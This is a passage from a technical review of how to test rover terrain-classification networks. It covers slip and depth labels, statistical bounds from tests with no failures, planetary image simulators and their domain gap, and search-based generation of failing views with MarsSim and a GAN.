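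A network trained to predict slip from images was tested on 35 sols kept out of its training. Pixels counted as unsafe if the slip was in roughly the top tenth or if the depth data showed a protruding rock. The network scored an AUROC of 0.874, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen unsafe pixel as worse than a randomly chosen safe one 87.4% of the time. The best of the earlier methods tested scored 0.816. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, the new network found 69.5% of the unsafe pixels.

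These figures are hard to turn into a claim about getting stuck. Perseverance rarely slipped much, so the top tenth includes ground that the rover crossed without trouble. Counting protruding rocks as unsafe mixes in a hazard that stereo vision already detects. Slip also depends on the vehicle, and the same sand causes more slip on a slope than on flat ground. The measurement covers the whole rover's movement, so it can't show which of the six wheels met the soft spot.

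A more serious limitation is that planners and the navigation software avoid ground that looks bad, so the data contain few measurements from it. For training, Chiu and colleagues used rocks and ripples that the rover had avoided as examples of bad terrain, but those examples record a judgement about appearance, much as human labels do. Slip can still reveal one important kind of error. If the wheels slipped badly on a stretch that a network had classified as bedrock, either the classification or the assumption that bedrock is safe was wrong.

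Stereo depth can confirm that something labelled as a big rock stands up from the ground, and it can measure the slope of a patch. It would help correct the big-rock labels in AI4Mars, but it would do little for the sand labels because it records only shape. A team would first have to find matching depth data, which AI4Mars doesn't include.

Orbital maps show the ground from another angle and in other light. They can confirm that a rover was in a dune field or on a wide area of exposed bedrock, or show that a whole series of labels is implausible. But a dangerous patch half a metre wide may fill only one or two pixels in the orbital images that planners use, and Lee and Chen consider orbital datasets too coarse for avoiding obstacles. A one-metre error in the rover's estimated position would also attach the label to the wrong patch. Most orbital terrain maps are also interpretations of images.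 Maps of thermal inertia, a measure of how slowly ground warms and cools, are an exception. Thermal inertia differs between loose material and solid rock, but orbital instruments measure it over areas far larger than a rover.

### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose a team has good labels and counts an image as a failure if the network breaks the limit on missed sand. Let p be the true failure rate. If the images are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is

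(1 − p)ⁿ

A clean result is still believable as long as this chance isn't too small. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For the 322 expert-labelled images in AI4Mars, the bound would be 0.9%, assuming each contained sand. For 966 images it would be 0.3%, and one failure among them would raise it to about 0.5%.

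The strength of the evidence about a hazard depends on the number of images containing it. Only two of the 322 images show a big rock. If a network passed on both, the exact formula would still give an upper bound of 78% on its failure rate for big rocks, so the result would be very weak evidence of reliability.

The images also have to be independent, and pictures from one drive seldom are. A common correction divides the number of images by a factor that depends on how similar the results are within a run:

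effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of images in each run and ρ is the correlation between results in the same run. Every image counts in full when ρ is 0, but a whole run counts as one image when ρ is 1, because all its images succeed or fail together. If the 966 images come in runs of 20 with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the effective number of images is about 92 and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 3.3%.

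This example is hypothetical. A real test set could have longer runs or a weaker correlation, and the correction is approximate when a test has no failures. Such a test also has no failures from which to measure the correlation, so a team would have to estimate it from milder errors, for instance by checking whether neighbouring images tend to have similar shares of missed sand. The correlation is strongest when the same image is used repeatedly. If the 966 images were really 322 images counted three times, the bound would return to 0.9% even if the 322 were fully independent.

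To test the requirement worked out earlier, at most one failure in 1,000 patches, the team would need about 3,000 independent patches. With the same runs and correlation, and one patch per image, they would need 31,500 images. That is almost as many as AI4Mars contains, and about a hundred times the number that experts labelled for its Curiosity test set.

Neither the 0.3% nor the 3.3% applies to terrain that the test set doesn't contain, however many images the network has passed.

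## Simulated terrain images, and how far results on them carry over

The S5Mars labellers took half an hour per image. At that pace, one person working full time would need about eight years (15,750 hours) to label 31,500 test images. A simulator labels its images automatically, and it can show terrain that no rover has photographed. *MARE* (Castilla-Arquillo and Olivares-Mendez, October 2026) released 5,040 labelled frames of simulated lunar ground, made with software that runs on a laptop.

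How much we can infer about a network's performance on real terrain from a high score on simulated images depends on how the simulator builds its scenes and whether anyone has compared the network's results on those images with its results on real photographs.

### How one scene gives an image and a label

A simulated scene starts with the shape of the ground, usually a height map. *Image Simulation for Space Applications with the SurRender Software* (Lebreton, Brochard and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Airbus simulator SurRender draws Jezero crater, where Perseverance landed. The scene combines heights measured from orbit, finer relief from a noise generator, and 12,000 rocks scattered over an area 300 metres square. The rocks are copies of one model, rotated and scaled at random. Another Martian scene uses orbital heights spaced 1 metre apart. A sand patch half a metre wide can fall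 between such measurements, so its shape in the scene would come from the noise generator rather than from measurement.

Simulated images of the Moon also contain invented detail. *PANGU v7 Maintenance and Upgrade of PANGU* (Martin and Dunstan, 2023) describes a lunar scene built from heights spaced 5 metres apart, using PANGU, a simulator that the University of Dundee developed with ESA's support. Craters smaller than 15 to 20 metres don't show up clearly at that spacing, so PANGU adds synthetic ones based on statistics. Most features in images from below 2,000 metres are synthetic, and the close-ups use a texture that resembles rough gravel on Earth. Simulated images for a rover would therefore show mostly invented detail, whereas those for a lander show mainly measured terrain for much of the descent.

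Each surface then needs a material, which determines how much sunlight it sends towards the camera. For a perfectly matte surface the rule is simple:

brightness ∝ albedo × cos(i)

Here albedo is the share of light that the surface reflects, and i is the angle between the Sun's direction and a line perpendicular to the ground. With the Sun 30 degrees above the horizon, flat ground with an albedo of 0.20 has a brightness of 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. Tilting the ground 20 degrees towards the Sun raises the brightness to 0.15, the same as flat ground with an albedo of 0.31. A simulator therefore has to get both slope and material right, or the network may learn a relation between brightness and terrain that doesn't hold on Mars. Both PANGU and SurRender also offer the Hapke function, a more realistic rule for powdery ground. It reproduces how such ground brightens and loses contrast when the Sun is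 directly behind the camera.

Next the simulator works out where the sunlight falls. MARE predicts shadows by going along each line of the height map in the Sun's direction and computing the height of the shadow over each cell from its neighbour on the sunward side:

s_k = max(s_{k−1}, z_{k−1}) − Δ × tan ε

In this formula, z is the height of the ground, s the height of the shadow, Δ the width of a cell and ε the Sun's elevation. Cell k is in shadow if s_k > z_k. Suppose a rock half a metre high stands on flat ground, the cells are 1 metre wide and the Sun is at 10 degrees. The shadow is 0.32 metres high over the next cell and 0.15 metres over the one after that. By the third cell it is below the ground, so two cells are dark.

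Light also reaches the ground from the sky and from nearby slopes. SurRender has a fast renderer, of the kind used in video games, and a slower one that traces individual rays of light. In the Jezero scene, the fast renderer left the shaded sides of rocks completely black, while ray tracing showed them lit by their surroundings. The fast renderer produced up to nine images a second, but a high-quality ray-traced image took about 300 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 images would take about 35 days, so it is tempting to use the fast renderer for large tests.

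Finally, a camera model projects the scene onto a grid of pixels, blurs and distorts it as a lens would, and adds noise.

To draw a pixel, the renderer must find which surface lies behind it, so it can label the pixel by recording that surface's class instead of its colour. In MARE, the software assigns each rock a class number when placing it. It projects craters and their rims onto the ground from a list of craters, and finds the rover's shadow by rendering the scene from the Sun's direction. *LuSNAR* (2024), a set of nine simulated lunar scenes, also provides depth and a class for every pixel.

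Labels made this way contain no mistakes from tired annotators, but they still depend on how features are defined. A crater rim fades gradually into the plain, and an expert might end it somewhere other than where MARE's crater map does. MARE's three networks for the front camera scored an IoU of only 0.19 to 0.23 on rims, which Castilla-Arquillo and Olivares-Mendez attribute to the rims' low relief.

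### What five simulators draw and label

The simulators differ more in the labels they provide than in the images they render. Besides PANGU, SurRender and MARE, the table includes CORTO, which makes images of celestial bodies and spacecraft, and MarsSim, which researchers at the University of Luxembourg built to test terrain networks.

| Simulator | What it renders | Labels and other exact outputs |
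|---|---|---|
| PANGU | Planets, moons and asteroids with craters, boulders and dunes; dusty air; detailed ordinary and thermal cameras | Height and slope maps; no terrain classes listed |
| SurRender | Solar System bodies and spacecraft, with ray-traced light and detailed cameras | Depth and slope maps, radiance and photon counts; no terrain classes listed |
| CORTO | Celestial and artificial bodies | Segmentation of a body's surface, but no simulation of terrain exploration |
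| MarsSim | Martian ground from a given rover position and orientation; no sensor model | Rock, bedrock, soil and sand |
| MARE | Cratered, rocky lunar ground from a moving rover; several kinds of camera and a laser scanner | Rocks, craters, rims, wheel tracks and shadows, with one class for all other ground; depth |

The entries for CORTO and MarsSim come from Attaoui and Pastore's *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025). They write that they use MarsSim because PANGU and SurRender cannot produce segmentation labels.

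The simulators' documentation is consistent with this claim. STAR-Dundee's 2024 datasheet for version 7, *PANGU*, lists images, laser and radar data, height maps, slope maps and terrain queries, but no map of terrain classes. Martin and Dunstan's account of what was new in that version doesn't include one either. For SurRender, Airbus's *SurRender software* (2018) shows five outputs, none of them class labels, and Airbus's current product page adds point clouds but no labels. Omission from a feature list is weaker evidence than an explicit statement that a feature is missing, so a team about to pay for a new simulator should ask the two suppliers first.

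A capable user could probably get some labels from either tool. The usual method is to render the scene a second time with the lights off and every surface painted a flat colour that stands for its class. PANGU places the boulders and dune fields itself, so it has the information needed to paint them. In the Jezero scene, though, one sandy texture covers all the ground between the rocks. A second rendering could separate rocks from ground but not sand from bedrock, because the scene contains no bedrock. Attaoui and Pastore consider the extra development costly, and it would include deciding where each material belongs.

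MARE is similarly limited because it puts all ground outside craters and tracks in a single class, "landscape". It can be used to test whether a network finds boulders in long shadows, but not whether it confuses sand with soil. Of the five, only MarsSim has the labels needed to test for that confusion, the one that matters most on Mars. MarsSim leaves out the camera's own effects, and Attaoui and Pastore use a GAN (a pair of networks trained against each other) to make its images look more like photographs.

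The wider choice of simulators is also limited. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Simulation for Planetary Robotic Perception and Autonomy*, surveyed 24 tools from 2020 onwards and checked their links on 19 September 2026. Their survey does not include PANGU, SurRender or CORTO. The "MarsSim" it lists is a different program with the same name, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023.

Sixteen of the tools concern rovers or terrain for them, and 14 have some public code, data or program, but a team that wants Martian terrain classes has far fewer to choose from. Kim and Kim list five tools as Mars rover simulators. They list semantic labels as an output of only one, and they found no public release of it. Oaisys, which Chiuchiarelli and colleagues used to get their terrain classes, is public, but its scenes are not specific to Mars.

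Kim and Kim also found that simulators rarely include a rover's operating limits. None of the 24 explicitly models communication delays or the limits of an onboard computer, and three model energy use. These omissions matter mostly for tests that simulate a whole rover driving. For image tests, a more serious limitation is that the survey compares what developers report about their tools and does not measure how closely any simulator's images match real photographs.

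### Splitting the domain gap into parts

The size of the domain gap, for one network and one score, is the score on simulated images minus the score on real ones. A single number doesn't tell a team what to fix. One way to split it is to make the simulation more realistic one part at a time and test the same network after each change. Let S₀ be the score on the original simulated images. S₁ is the score after adding the real camera's blur and noise, S₂ after also matching the light and dust, and S₃ after also replacing the invented terrain with a copy of a real place. R is the score on real photographs of that place. Then

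S₀ − R = (S₀ − S₁) + (S₁ − S₂) + (S₂ − S₃) + (S₃ − R)

With made-up scores of 0.85, 0.81, 0.74, 0.68 and 0.60, the total gap of 0.25 splits into 0.04 for the camera, 0.07 for light and dust, 0.06 for the terrain and 0.08 that none of the changes reproduced. The order of the changes affects the split, because noise does more harm in a dark image than in a bright one. All the scores except R use simulated labels, so a team can measure the first three parts, but not the last, without labelling a photograph.

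The cleanest test of whether results on simulated images carry over to real ones needs a digital copy of real ground. *3D Ground Truth For Simulating Rover Imagery 3D Vision Testing* (Paar, Traxler and colleagues, 2021) describes such a copy, a textured model with a resolution of 2 millimetres, built from 1,754 photographs of a Mars-like site in the Canary Islands. The researchers rendered 101 stereo pairs along a 10-metre path and gave them to a program that works out a camera's route from its images, with results they call satisfactory. Their ground truth covered the terrain's shape and the camera's position, but not the terrain class. To test a terrain classifier, a team could mark the sand once on such a model, render it from the positions of the original photographs, and compare the network's output on each photograph and its rendered copy. Because the textures come from photographs,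 they include the sunlight and shadows of that day. This helps to isolate errors of shape, but it makes the model of little use for testing different sunlight.

Without such a copy, developers compare simulated and real pictures of similar ground. STAR-Dundee validates PANGU by eye, by image statistics and by running image-processing algorithms on real and simulated pictures of the same surface. Running the algorithms is the most useful of these for a terrain network, because the network may react to fine texture that people overlook. Lebreton and colleagues compared SurRender's pictures of the asteroids Itokawa and Vesta with real ones. Apart from a shift in position, the only difference they noticed was slightly less grain in the simulated terrain. That difference hardly matters for steering past an asteroid, but it could matter a lot for telling sand from soil, which differ largely in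 texture.

**Light and dust.** A simulator is especially useful here because the team can move the Sun without changing anything else. Castilla-Arquillo and Olivares-Mendez drove a simulated rover along the same 5 metres under six Sun elevations and recorded how much of the ground its stereo vision could map.

| Sun elevation | Sunlit ground mapped | Shadowed ground mapped |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 93.4% | 84.7% |
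| 20° | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| 45° | 74.2% | 46.8% |

Stereo vision mapped less sunlit ground as the Sun rose, because a high Sun washes out the small shadows that give lunar soil its texture. The figures for shadowed ground with the Sun at 45 degrees cover only 0.3% of the pixels, mostly small patches behind rocks and crater rims. These results measure how sensitive an algorithm is to light. To learn how much of the domain gap comes from light, a team would also have to photograph one real place at several times of day and check whether the results change in the same way.

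MARE's developers compared predicted shadows with rendered ones and report an IoU of 0.79 when the Sun is at 25 degrees or lower. The formula above predicts the shadows and the game engine renders them, both from the same height map. Their agreement therefore shows that the software is consistent with itself, not that its shadows match those on the Moon.

Dust in the Martian atmosphere scatters light into shadows. PANGU models scattering by both gas and dust, but SurRender had no atmosphere model in 2021, and its Jezero scene used a uniform sky. STAR-Dundee's list of camera effects doesn't include dust on the lens, so a team that wants to claim safety with a dirty lens would have to add it to the simulation.

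**Camera.** The camera is the easiest part to simulate accurately, because engineers can test the real one before launch and even afterwards. Lebreton and colleagues had incomplete data about the optics of a camera on a cargo spacecraft, but they had images it took as the spacecraft approached the International Space Station. They measured the blur on distant images in which the station was smaller than a pixel, estimated the noise from the background, and set the sensitivity by comparing real and simulated signals. With the station 22 to 59 kilometres away and 3 to 9 pixels wide, they could not tell the simulated images from the real ones. In a close-up rendered without the detector model, the simulated background was black, while the real one showed lens flare and a fixed pattern of noise.

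They also vary a camera's distortion, noise and blur separately around their expected values and look at how each changes the image. For a terrain network, the useful result would be how much each variation raises the dangerous miss rate. If that rate hardly changes across the plausible range of blur, the team can stop refining the blur model.

Average results on simulated images can be misleading if the mix of scenes is unrealistic, even when each scene is rendered perfectly. MARE deliberately uses routes that head for craters and rocks, which a real planner would avoid. The mix can have a large effect on scores. On wheel tracks, the same network design scored an IoU of 0.14 with the front camera and 0.94 with the rear one, because the front camera only sees tracks far away, when the rover turns or crosses its own path.

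A team can estimate how the mix of scenes affects the results by counting how often each kind of scene occurs in the simulated set and in mission images, then weighting the results to match the mission. Suppose a network misses 1% of clean dunes and 10% of patchy sand. If the simulator draws the two equally often, the measured miss rate is 5.5%. If nine in ten scenes on the planned route are patchy sand and the rest are clean dunes, the expected rate is 9.1%. The counting needs only one label per real scene, instead of one per pixel. But this method can't account for scenes that the simulator can't draw, such as a thin crust over loose sand, because they have no measured miss rate.

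### One network on simulated and real images

Castilla-Arquillo and Olivares-Mendez ran their networks on both kinds of image. They trained on six simulated maps and tested on 585 front-camera frames from a seventh kind of terrain, which was absent from the training data. The best network in that test, a U-Net, had an mIoU of 0.60 for objects and 0.85 for shadows. As with the S5Mars scores, easy classes raise the average for objects. Sky scored 0.99, while small rocks, boulders, craters, rims and tracks averaged only 0.37.

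They then applied the networks, without further training, to 84 real frames a rover had taken in the LunaLab, an indoor copy of the lunar surface. Nobody had labelled those pixels, so the developers could not score the results and judged them by eye. The U-Net recognised rocks and correctly labelled the floor as landscape. Some of the failures involved things that do not exist in the simulator. The networks often mistook the walls and a model of a lander for boulders, and classified glare from the artificial sun as a sunlit object.

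In the simulator, the U-Net scored 0.85 on shadows and another network, SegFormer, scored 0.80. On the real frames, judged by eye, the U-Net produced false patches of rover shadow, and SegFormer isolated the shadows of the rover and the rocks more accurately. A team that chose its shadow network by simulated score would therefore have chosen the one that looked worse in the LunaLab.

The real frames were greyscale, came from different cameras and showed a different rover, so the trial can't show which difference from the simulated images caused which error. A team could still measure an IoU for real boulders and compare it with the simulated 0.43 by labelling all 84 frames, which would take about 42 hours at half an hour per image. The frames come from only seven drives, so they would count as fewer than 84 independent images.

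Another experiment in the same work went in the opposite direction, testing Depth Anything V2, a network trained on large general image collections to estimate distance from a single image, on MARE's test images. Without further training, and with its output rescaled to fit each image, the network had an average relative error of 0.18. After ten rounds of training on MARE images, the error fell to 0.027. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the retrained network predicted distances in metres without the rescaling. Castilla-Arquillo and Olivares-Mendez also warn that part of the accuracy probably comes from the simulated camera's constant height and tilt. If every pixel near the bottom of the image always shows ground at about the same distance, a network can learn distance from the pixel's position and make little use of the terrain's appearance. This shortcut would fail on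 a real rover, whose camera tilts as it drives over rocks.

Scores from networks trained separately on each kind of image don't measure the gap between simulated and real images. Lee and Chen, for example, trained their design on each real or synthetic set before testing it on that set. Their scores show that the sets differ in difficulty, but they don't show that a network trained in a simulator does well on Mars.

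### Why simulated scores cannot settle the matter

A theorem by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues makes precise what simulated scores leave open. It applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a pixel is sand. For a model h, let e_S(h) be the share of simulated pixels it gets wrong and e_R(h) the share of real ones. Then

e_R(h) ≤ e_S(h) + D + λ

D is a distance between the simulated and real images. Two models may disagree with each other more often on one set than on the other, and D is the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all pairs of models of the kind the team could train. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any one of these models has on the two sets. If h* is the model with that error, then λ = e_S(h*) + e_R(h*).

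The bound follows from adding three inequalities. On real images, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is also wrong, so e_R(h) is at most their disagreement on real images plus e_R(h*). By the definition of D, their disagreement on real images is at most their disagreement on simulated images plus D. Wherever two models disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their disagreement on simulated images is at most e_S(h) + e_S(h*).

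A team can measure the simulated error exactly for its test set. It can also estimate D from unlabelled photographs, since checking whether two models disagree doesn't require labels. A common shortcut is to train another network to tell simulated images from real ones. If that network is wrong on a share q of new images, D is roughly 1 − 2q. When the network can only guess, q is 0.5 and D is zero. When it is wrong on only 5% of images, D is 0.90, and the theorem guarantees only that the real error is no higher than 90% plus the other two terms. A network can recognise a simulator's style from just a few clues, many of them irrelevant to finding sand, so the guarantee is often useless even if the terrain network transfers well.

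Better rendering could shrink D, but not λ. Suppose 5% of the ground on a route is loose sand under a crust that looks exactly like firm soil, and the simulator draws the same surface but labels it soil. The images match, so D is zero. A network that calls the crust soil makes no errors in the simulator, but on Mars it mislabels 5% of the pixels, the ones showing ground that could trap the rover. No other network could have a lower combined error across the two sets, because one that called the crust sand would be right on Mars and wrong in the simulator. So λ is 0.05 and accounts for the entire real error.

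The simulated images, their labels and the unlabelled photographs would all be the same if that crust really were firm. Estimating λ therefore requires real labels, and for the crust those labels have to record how the ground behaves. A simulator alone cannot complete a safety argument, however realistic its images become. A team that has real labels can test its network on them directly, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the limits of simulated evidence than for calculating an error rate.

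### Correcting simulated scores with a few real labels

Real labels are expensive, so it makes sense to get as much as possible out of each one. A statistical method called control variates does this by combining a small real test with a large simulated one. Suppose a team has labelled photographs of n real scenes, and has built a simulated copy of each. It also has N other simulated scenes. The corrected estimate of the network's mean score on real scenes is

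corrected mean = R̄ − c × (S̄ₙ − S̄_N)

where R̄ is the mean score on the n real scenes, S̄ₙ the mean on their simulated copies, S̄_N the mean on the N other simulated scenes, and c a number that sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the network scores 0.60 on the real scenes, 0.70 on their simulated copies and 0.74 on the other simulated scenes. The copies are harder than the others, so the team probably happened to photograph difficult ground. With c at 0.8, the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.8 × (0.74 − 0.70) = 0.632. The domain gap itself doesn't distort the estimate here. If the simulator raised every score by 0.1, the difference between the two simulated means would stay the same.

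How much the correction helps depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores on real scenes and on their copies. With σ_R and σ_S for the spread of real and simulated scores, the best value of c and the resulting standard error are

c = ρ × (σ_R / σ_S) × N / (N + n)

standard error = (σ_R / √n) × √(1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true mean. With 50 real scenes, no simulated ones, and a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 0.3 / √50 = 0.042. The table shows how adding 10,000 simulated scenes affects the standard error.

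| Correlation | Standard error | Real scenes needed for the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.042 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 67 |
| 0.8 | 0.026 | 138 |
| 0.95 | 0.014 | 490 |

Ten thousand simulated scenes are worth 88 real ones at a correlation of 0.8, but only two at 0.2. Rendering more would hardly help, since N / (N + n) is already 0.995 and cannot exceed 1. Improving the simulator so that the same scenes are hard in simulation and in reality would help a great deal.

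A badly chosen c can make the estimate less precise than ignoring the simulator. For example, adding the full difference between the simulated means (c = 1) when the correlation is 0.2 gives a larger standard error, 0.054. The team also has to estimate the correlation from the 50 pairs. If the estimate is 0.8, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.88, and the standard error anywhere from 0.032 to 0.020.

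The method depends on how accurate the simulated copies are. The Canary Islands model shows that a copy can reproduce the shape of terrain in great detail. POLAR-Sim, one of the tools in Kim and Kim's survey, includes terrain meshes and annotations that extend NASA's POLAR images of artificial lunar ground. A copy for testing a terrain network also needs the right material in the right place, so someone has to identify the sand before the simulator can render it. This is feasible for 50 scenes that experts have already labelled.

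The harder condition is that the other 10,000 images must show the same mixture of terrain, light and viewpoints as the copies would show on average. Otherwise, the difference between the two simulated means is no longer due to sampling chance alone. If the network scores 0.05 higher on the 10,000 scenes because a generator spread the sand too neatly, the corrected mean will be 0.04 too high at a c of 0.8. This error is larger than the standard error of 0.026, and adding more images would not reduce it.

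Even a perfect correction improves only an average score, but the rover's requirement is about rare failures. If a network fails on one patch in 1,000, a test on 50 real patches has a 95% chance of containing no failures. The team then has no real failures to correlate with the simulated ones, and its upper bound on the failure rate stays at about 6%, nearly sixty times the limit of one in 1,000.

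## Searching a simulator for images on which the network fails

A simulator can supply enough images to include rare failures, but if a team points the simulated camera at random, most of the images may show ground that the network handles well. Search-based testing instead uses the results so far to choose the next view. When the network does badly on one view, a program tries similar views and keeps those on which the network does worst.

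Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, describe DESIGNATE, a method of this kind. They tried it on a Mars terrain network from a project with ESA and on one that recognises cars in city streets.

### From a camera position to a score

On Mars, the search controls only the position and direction of the camera in MarsSim. For each choice, MarsSim outputs a label map, which gives the class of every pixel. A GAN called Pix2PixHD then turns the label map into a realistic picture. Attaoui and colleagues trained it on AI4Mars photographs paired with their human-made labels, so it fills an area marked as sand with the kind of texture that sand has in those photographs. The network under test classifies the picture, and the program compares the result with the label map:

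score(x) = mIoU of f(G(m(x))) against m(x)

Here x is the camera's position and direction, m(x) the label map, G the GAN and f the network. The label map is both the source of the picture and the correct answer, so the score is meaningful only if the picture matches the label map.

This calculation doesn't use MarsSim's own rendered image, so two views with the same label map should give the same picture, even if the Sun is low in one and high in the other. The search might find that the network fails when small rocks lie far away on a sand field, but it can't find failures in long shadows.

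Views that are mostly sky are useless as terrain tests, so the program gives them a score of 2, which is worse than any real score because the search looks for low values. In the form that Attaoui and Pastore give, the first quantity to minimise is

F_accuracy = 2 if sky covers at least 70% of the image, otherwise mIoU

The network under test was a DeepLabV3, a standard design for semantic segmentation, trained on 16,064 AI4Mars images. Its mIoU, computed for each image and then averaged over 966 real test images, was 0.49. This figure isn't comparable with scores that pool the pixels of a whole test set, such as the 0.882 on MarsScapes, because missing one small rock can greatly lower a single image's score. If an image contains soil, sand and one small rock, and the network gets everything right except the rock, the mIoU is about (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67.

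For city streets, Attaoui and colleagues scored images only by the IoU for cars, since safety depends on detecting them. For Mars, they averaged the IoU over all classes, so the search may focus on images where the network mistakes bedrock for big rock, an error that only makes the rover take a detour. A rover team could instead have the search maximise the dangerous miss rate, so that it looks for images where the network classifies sand as soil or bedrock.

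### Keeping failures that differ from one another

A search that minimised only mIoU might return hundreds of nearly identical views of one bad spot. DESIGNATE therefore keeps an archive of images and also minimises each new image's similarity to those already in it. Comparing pixels wouldn't work well, because turning the camera slightly shifts all of them. Instead, a network called ResNet50, which learned from a large collection of general photographs, summarises each image as a list of numbers. Let d be the distance between the new image's list and the closest list in the archive. The second quantity to minimise is

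F_similarity = 2 if d < T, otherwise 1 / (1 + d)

The threshold T is a typical distance between two images in a set of 1,000 random images. Attaoui and Pastore give T as 12 for the Mars tests. An image at a distance of 15 scores 1/16, or about 0.06, and one at a distance of 11 scores 2.

The program never archives an image with too much sky. It adds any other image farther than T from everything in the archive, whatever its mIoU. A closer image replaces its nearest neighbour if its mIoU is lower, and otherwise the program discards it. Suppose the archive holds a view of a dune with an mIoU of 0.40. A similar view with an mIoU of 0.35 would replace it, and one with 0.45 would be discarded. An unrelated view of flat soil would be added even with an mIoU of 0.90. The archive ends up holding the worst image found for each kind of scene, including kinds that the network segments well.

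DESIGNATE chooses new views with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with two or more goals. The program draws five groups of 12 random camera placements and starts with the group that contains the placement with the lowest mIoU. In each round, it makes new placements by mixing the coordinates of two good ones and adding small random changes.

Each image has two scores, so the algorithm ranks images by dominance. One image dominates another if it is no worse on either score and better on at least one. An image with an mIoU of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.06 dominates one with 0.50 and 0.07, but not one with 0.40 and 0.05. Images that no other image dominates rank highest, and among images of equal rank the algorithm prefers those whose scores have few close neighbours. The best 12 of the old and new placements survive to the next round. As the archive fills, views of places it already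 covers get worse similarity scores, which pushes the search toward new places. Attaoui and colleagues ran 100 rounds, or about 1,200 images, and repeated the whole search ten times.

### What the search found on simulated Mars

They compared DESIGNATE with random camera placements and with DeepJanus, an older search method that looks for pairs of similar images where the network gets one right and the other wrong. They also ran both searches without the GAN, giving the network MarsSim's rendered images directly. The last row of the table shows the same network's result on real photographs.

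| Images | Average number per run | Lowest quarter scored below | Median mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | 764 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Random placements, with GAN | 1,031 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| DeepJanus, with GAN | 954 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| DeepJanus, without GAN | 986 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| DESIGNATE, without GAN | 1,151 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Real AI4Mars test images | 966 (one fixed set) | 0.26 | 0.44 |

With the GAN, DESIGNATE found harder images than random placement did. When one image from each set was compared, the DESIGNATE image had the lower mIoU about 64% of the time. Its images were also more varied. Attaoui and Pastore measured the distance from each image to its closest neighbour, and the median was 12.8 for DESIGNATE and 5.9 for random placement.

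The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the search, because the random figures cover all relevant images, while DESIGNATE's cover only its archive, from which the program has removed the easier of any two similar views. Applying the same rule to the random images would probably lower their median too. However, a variant of DESIGNATE that minimised only mIoU and kept all its images still had a median of 0.54, so the search itself seems to account for much of the difference.

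The last row of the table is more troubling because the network averaged slightly lower on ordinary photographs from Mars (0.49) than on images that a search had picked for being difficult (0.50). It averaged 0.62 on random GAN images, so these were easier than the real photographs. The GAN may render each class more cleanly than it appears on Mars, MarsSim may contain simpler scenes, or faults in the human labels may be lowering the real score. Whatever the reason, an archive with a median of 0.49 doesn't show that the search found unusually hard terrain.

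### Are the failures without the GAN real?

DESIGNATE without the GAN scored lowest. Attaoui and colleagues attribute this to MarsSim's low fidelity. They think the rendered images are often so unrealistic that the network makes mistakes it would not make on Mars, and that the GAN keeps these false failures out of the results.

The results on city streets seem to support them. Those tests used AirSim, a more realistic simulator, and removing the GAN from DESIGNATE raised the median IoU for cars from 0.77 to 0.84. The search therefore found fewer failures without it, the opposite of what happened on Mars.

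On the same streets, however, DeepJanus had a median of 0.74 without the GAN and 0.87 with it, so removing the GAN produced more failures, as it did on Mars. Attaoui and colleagues inspected the images and found that most of the failures involved distant cars only a few pixels in size. The two networks' tasks also differ, because a car has a recognisable outline even in a crude rendering, whereas sand and soil differ largely in texture, which is hard to simulate. This may explain the contrast between Mars and the city as much as the quality of the simulators does.

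The 0.32 may also arise because the network depends on the particular textures in AI4Mars and fails on plausible ground that looks slightly different. The GAN would then hide a real weakness by repainting every surface with textures like those in AI4Mars. The published scores fit either explanation, and both could be partly true.

Running the network on random MarsSim images without the GAN would take little effort and help show how much the search contributed. Attaoui and colleagues did not include this baseline for either environment. If the median were also about 0.32, the search would have added little, and the low score would mostly reflect the simulator. If it were 0.60, the search would have found particular views on which the network fails. *DESIGNATOR* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025) presents a toolset that combines MarsSim with DESIGNATE and lets users choose the search strategy. The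 University of Luxembourg has put the software online, so other teams could run this baseline.

A team could also take the views on which the network failed without the GAN and pass their label maps through the GAN. If the network still fails, the cause is probably the arrangement of the terrain. If the failure disappears, the cause is more likely the rendered surface, and someone who knows Mars has to judge whether ground there could look like the rendering.

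This judgement needs care, because an unrealistic image can still be a fair test. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an image as valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task, and treats realism separately. By this definition, a crude rendering that every geologist recognises as sand is valid, and a network's failure on it needs an explanation.

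Software can do some of the checking, but it is biased against images unlike those it was trained on. Riccio and Tonella tested two automated validators, which agreed with human assessors 78% of the time. Both use a network that learned to reconstruct the original training images, and they reject a new image if the network reconstructs it badly. They had difficulty with simple images that differed from the original dataset but that people still considered valid. A validator trained on AI4Mars might reject an image of a new kind of dune because the dataset doesn't contain one.

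The most convincing check is to rebuild simulated scenes in the real world. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports such an experiment with software that interprets pictures of a car's interior. The researchers recreated a random sample of failing and passing scenes in a real vehicle, using three people, a baby doll and objects such as a phone and a drinks can. The software's performance on the simulated and real images agreed in 89% of the 53 resulting pairs.

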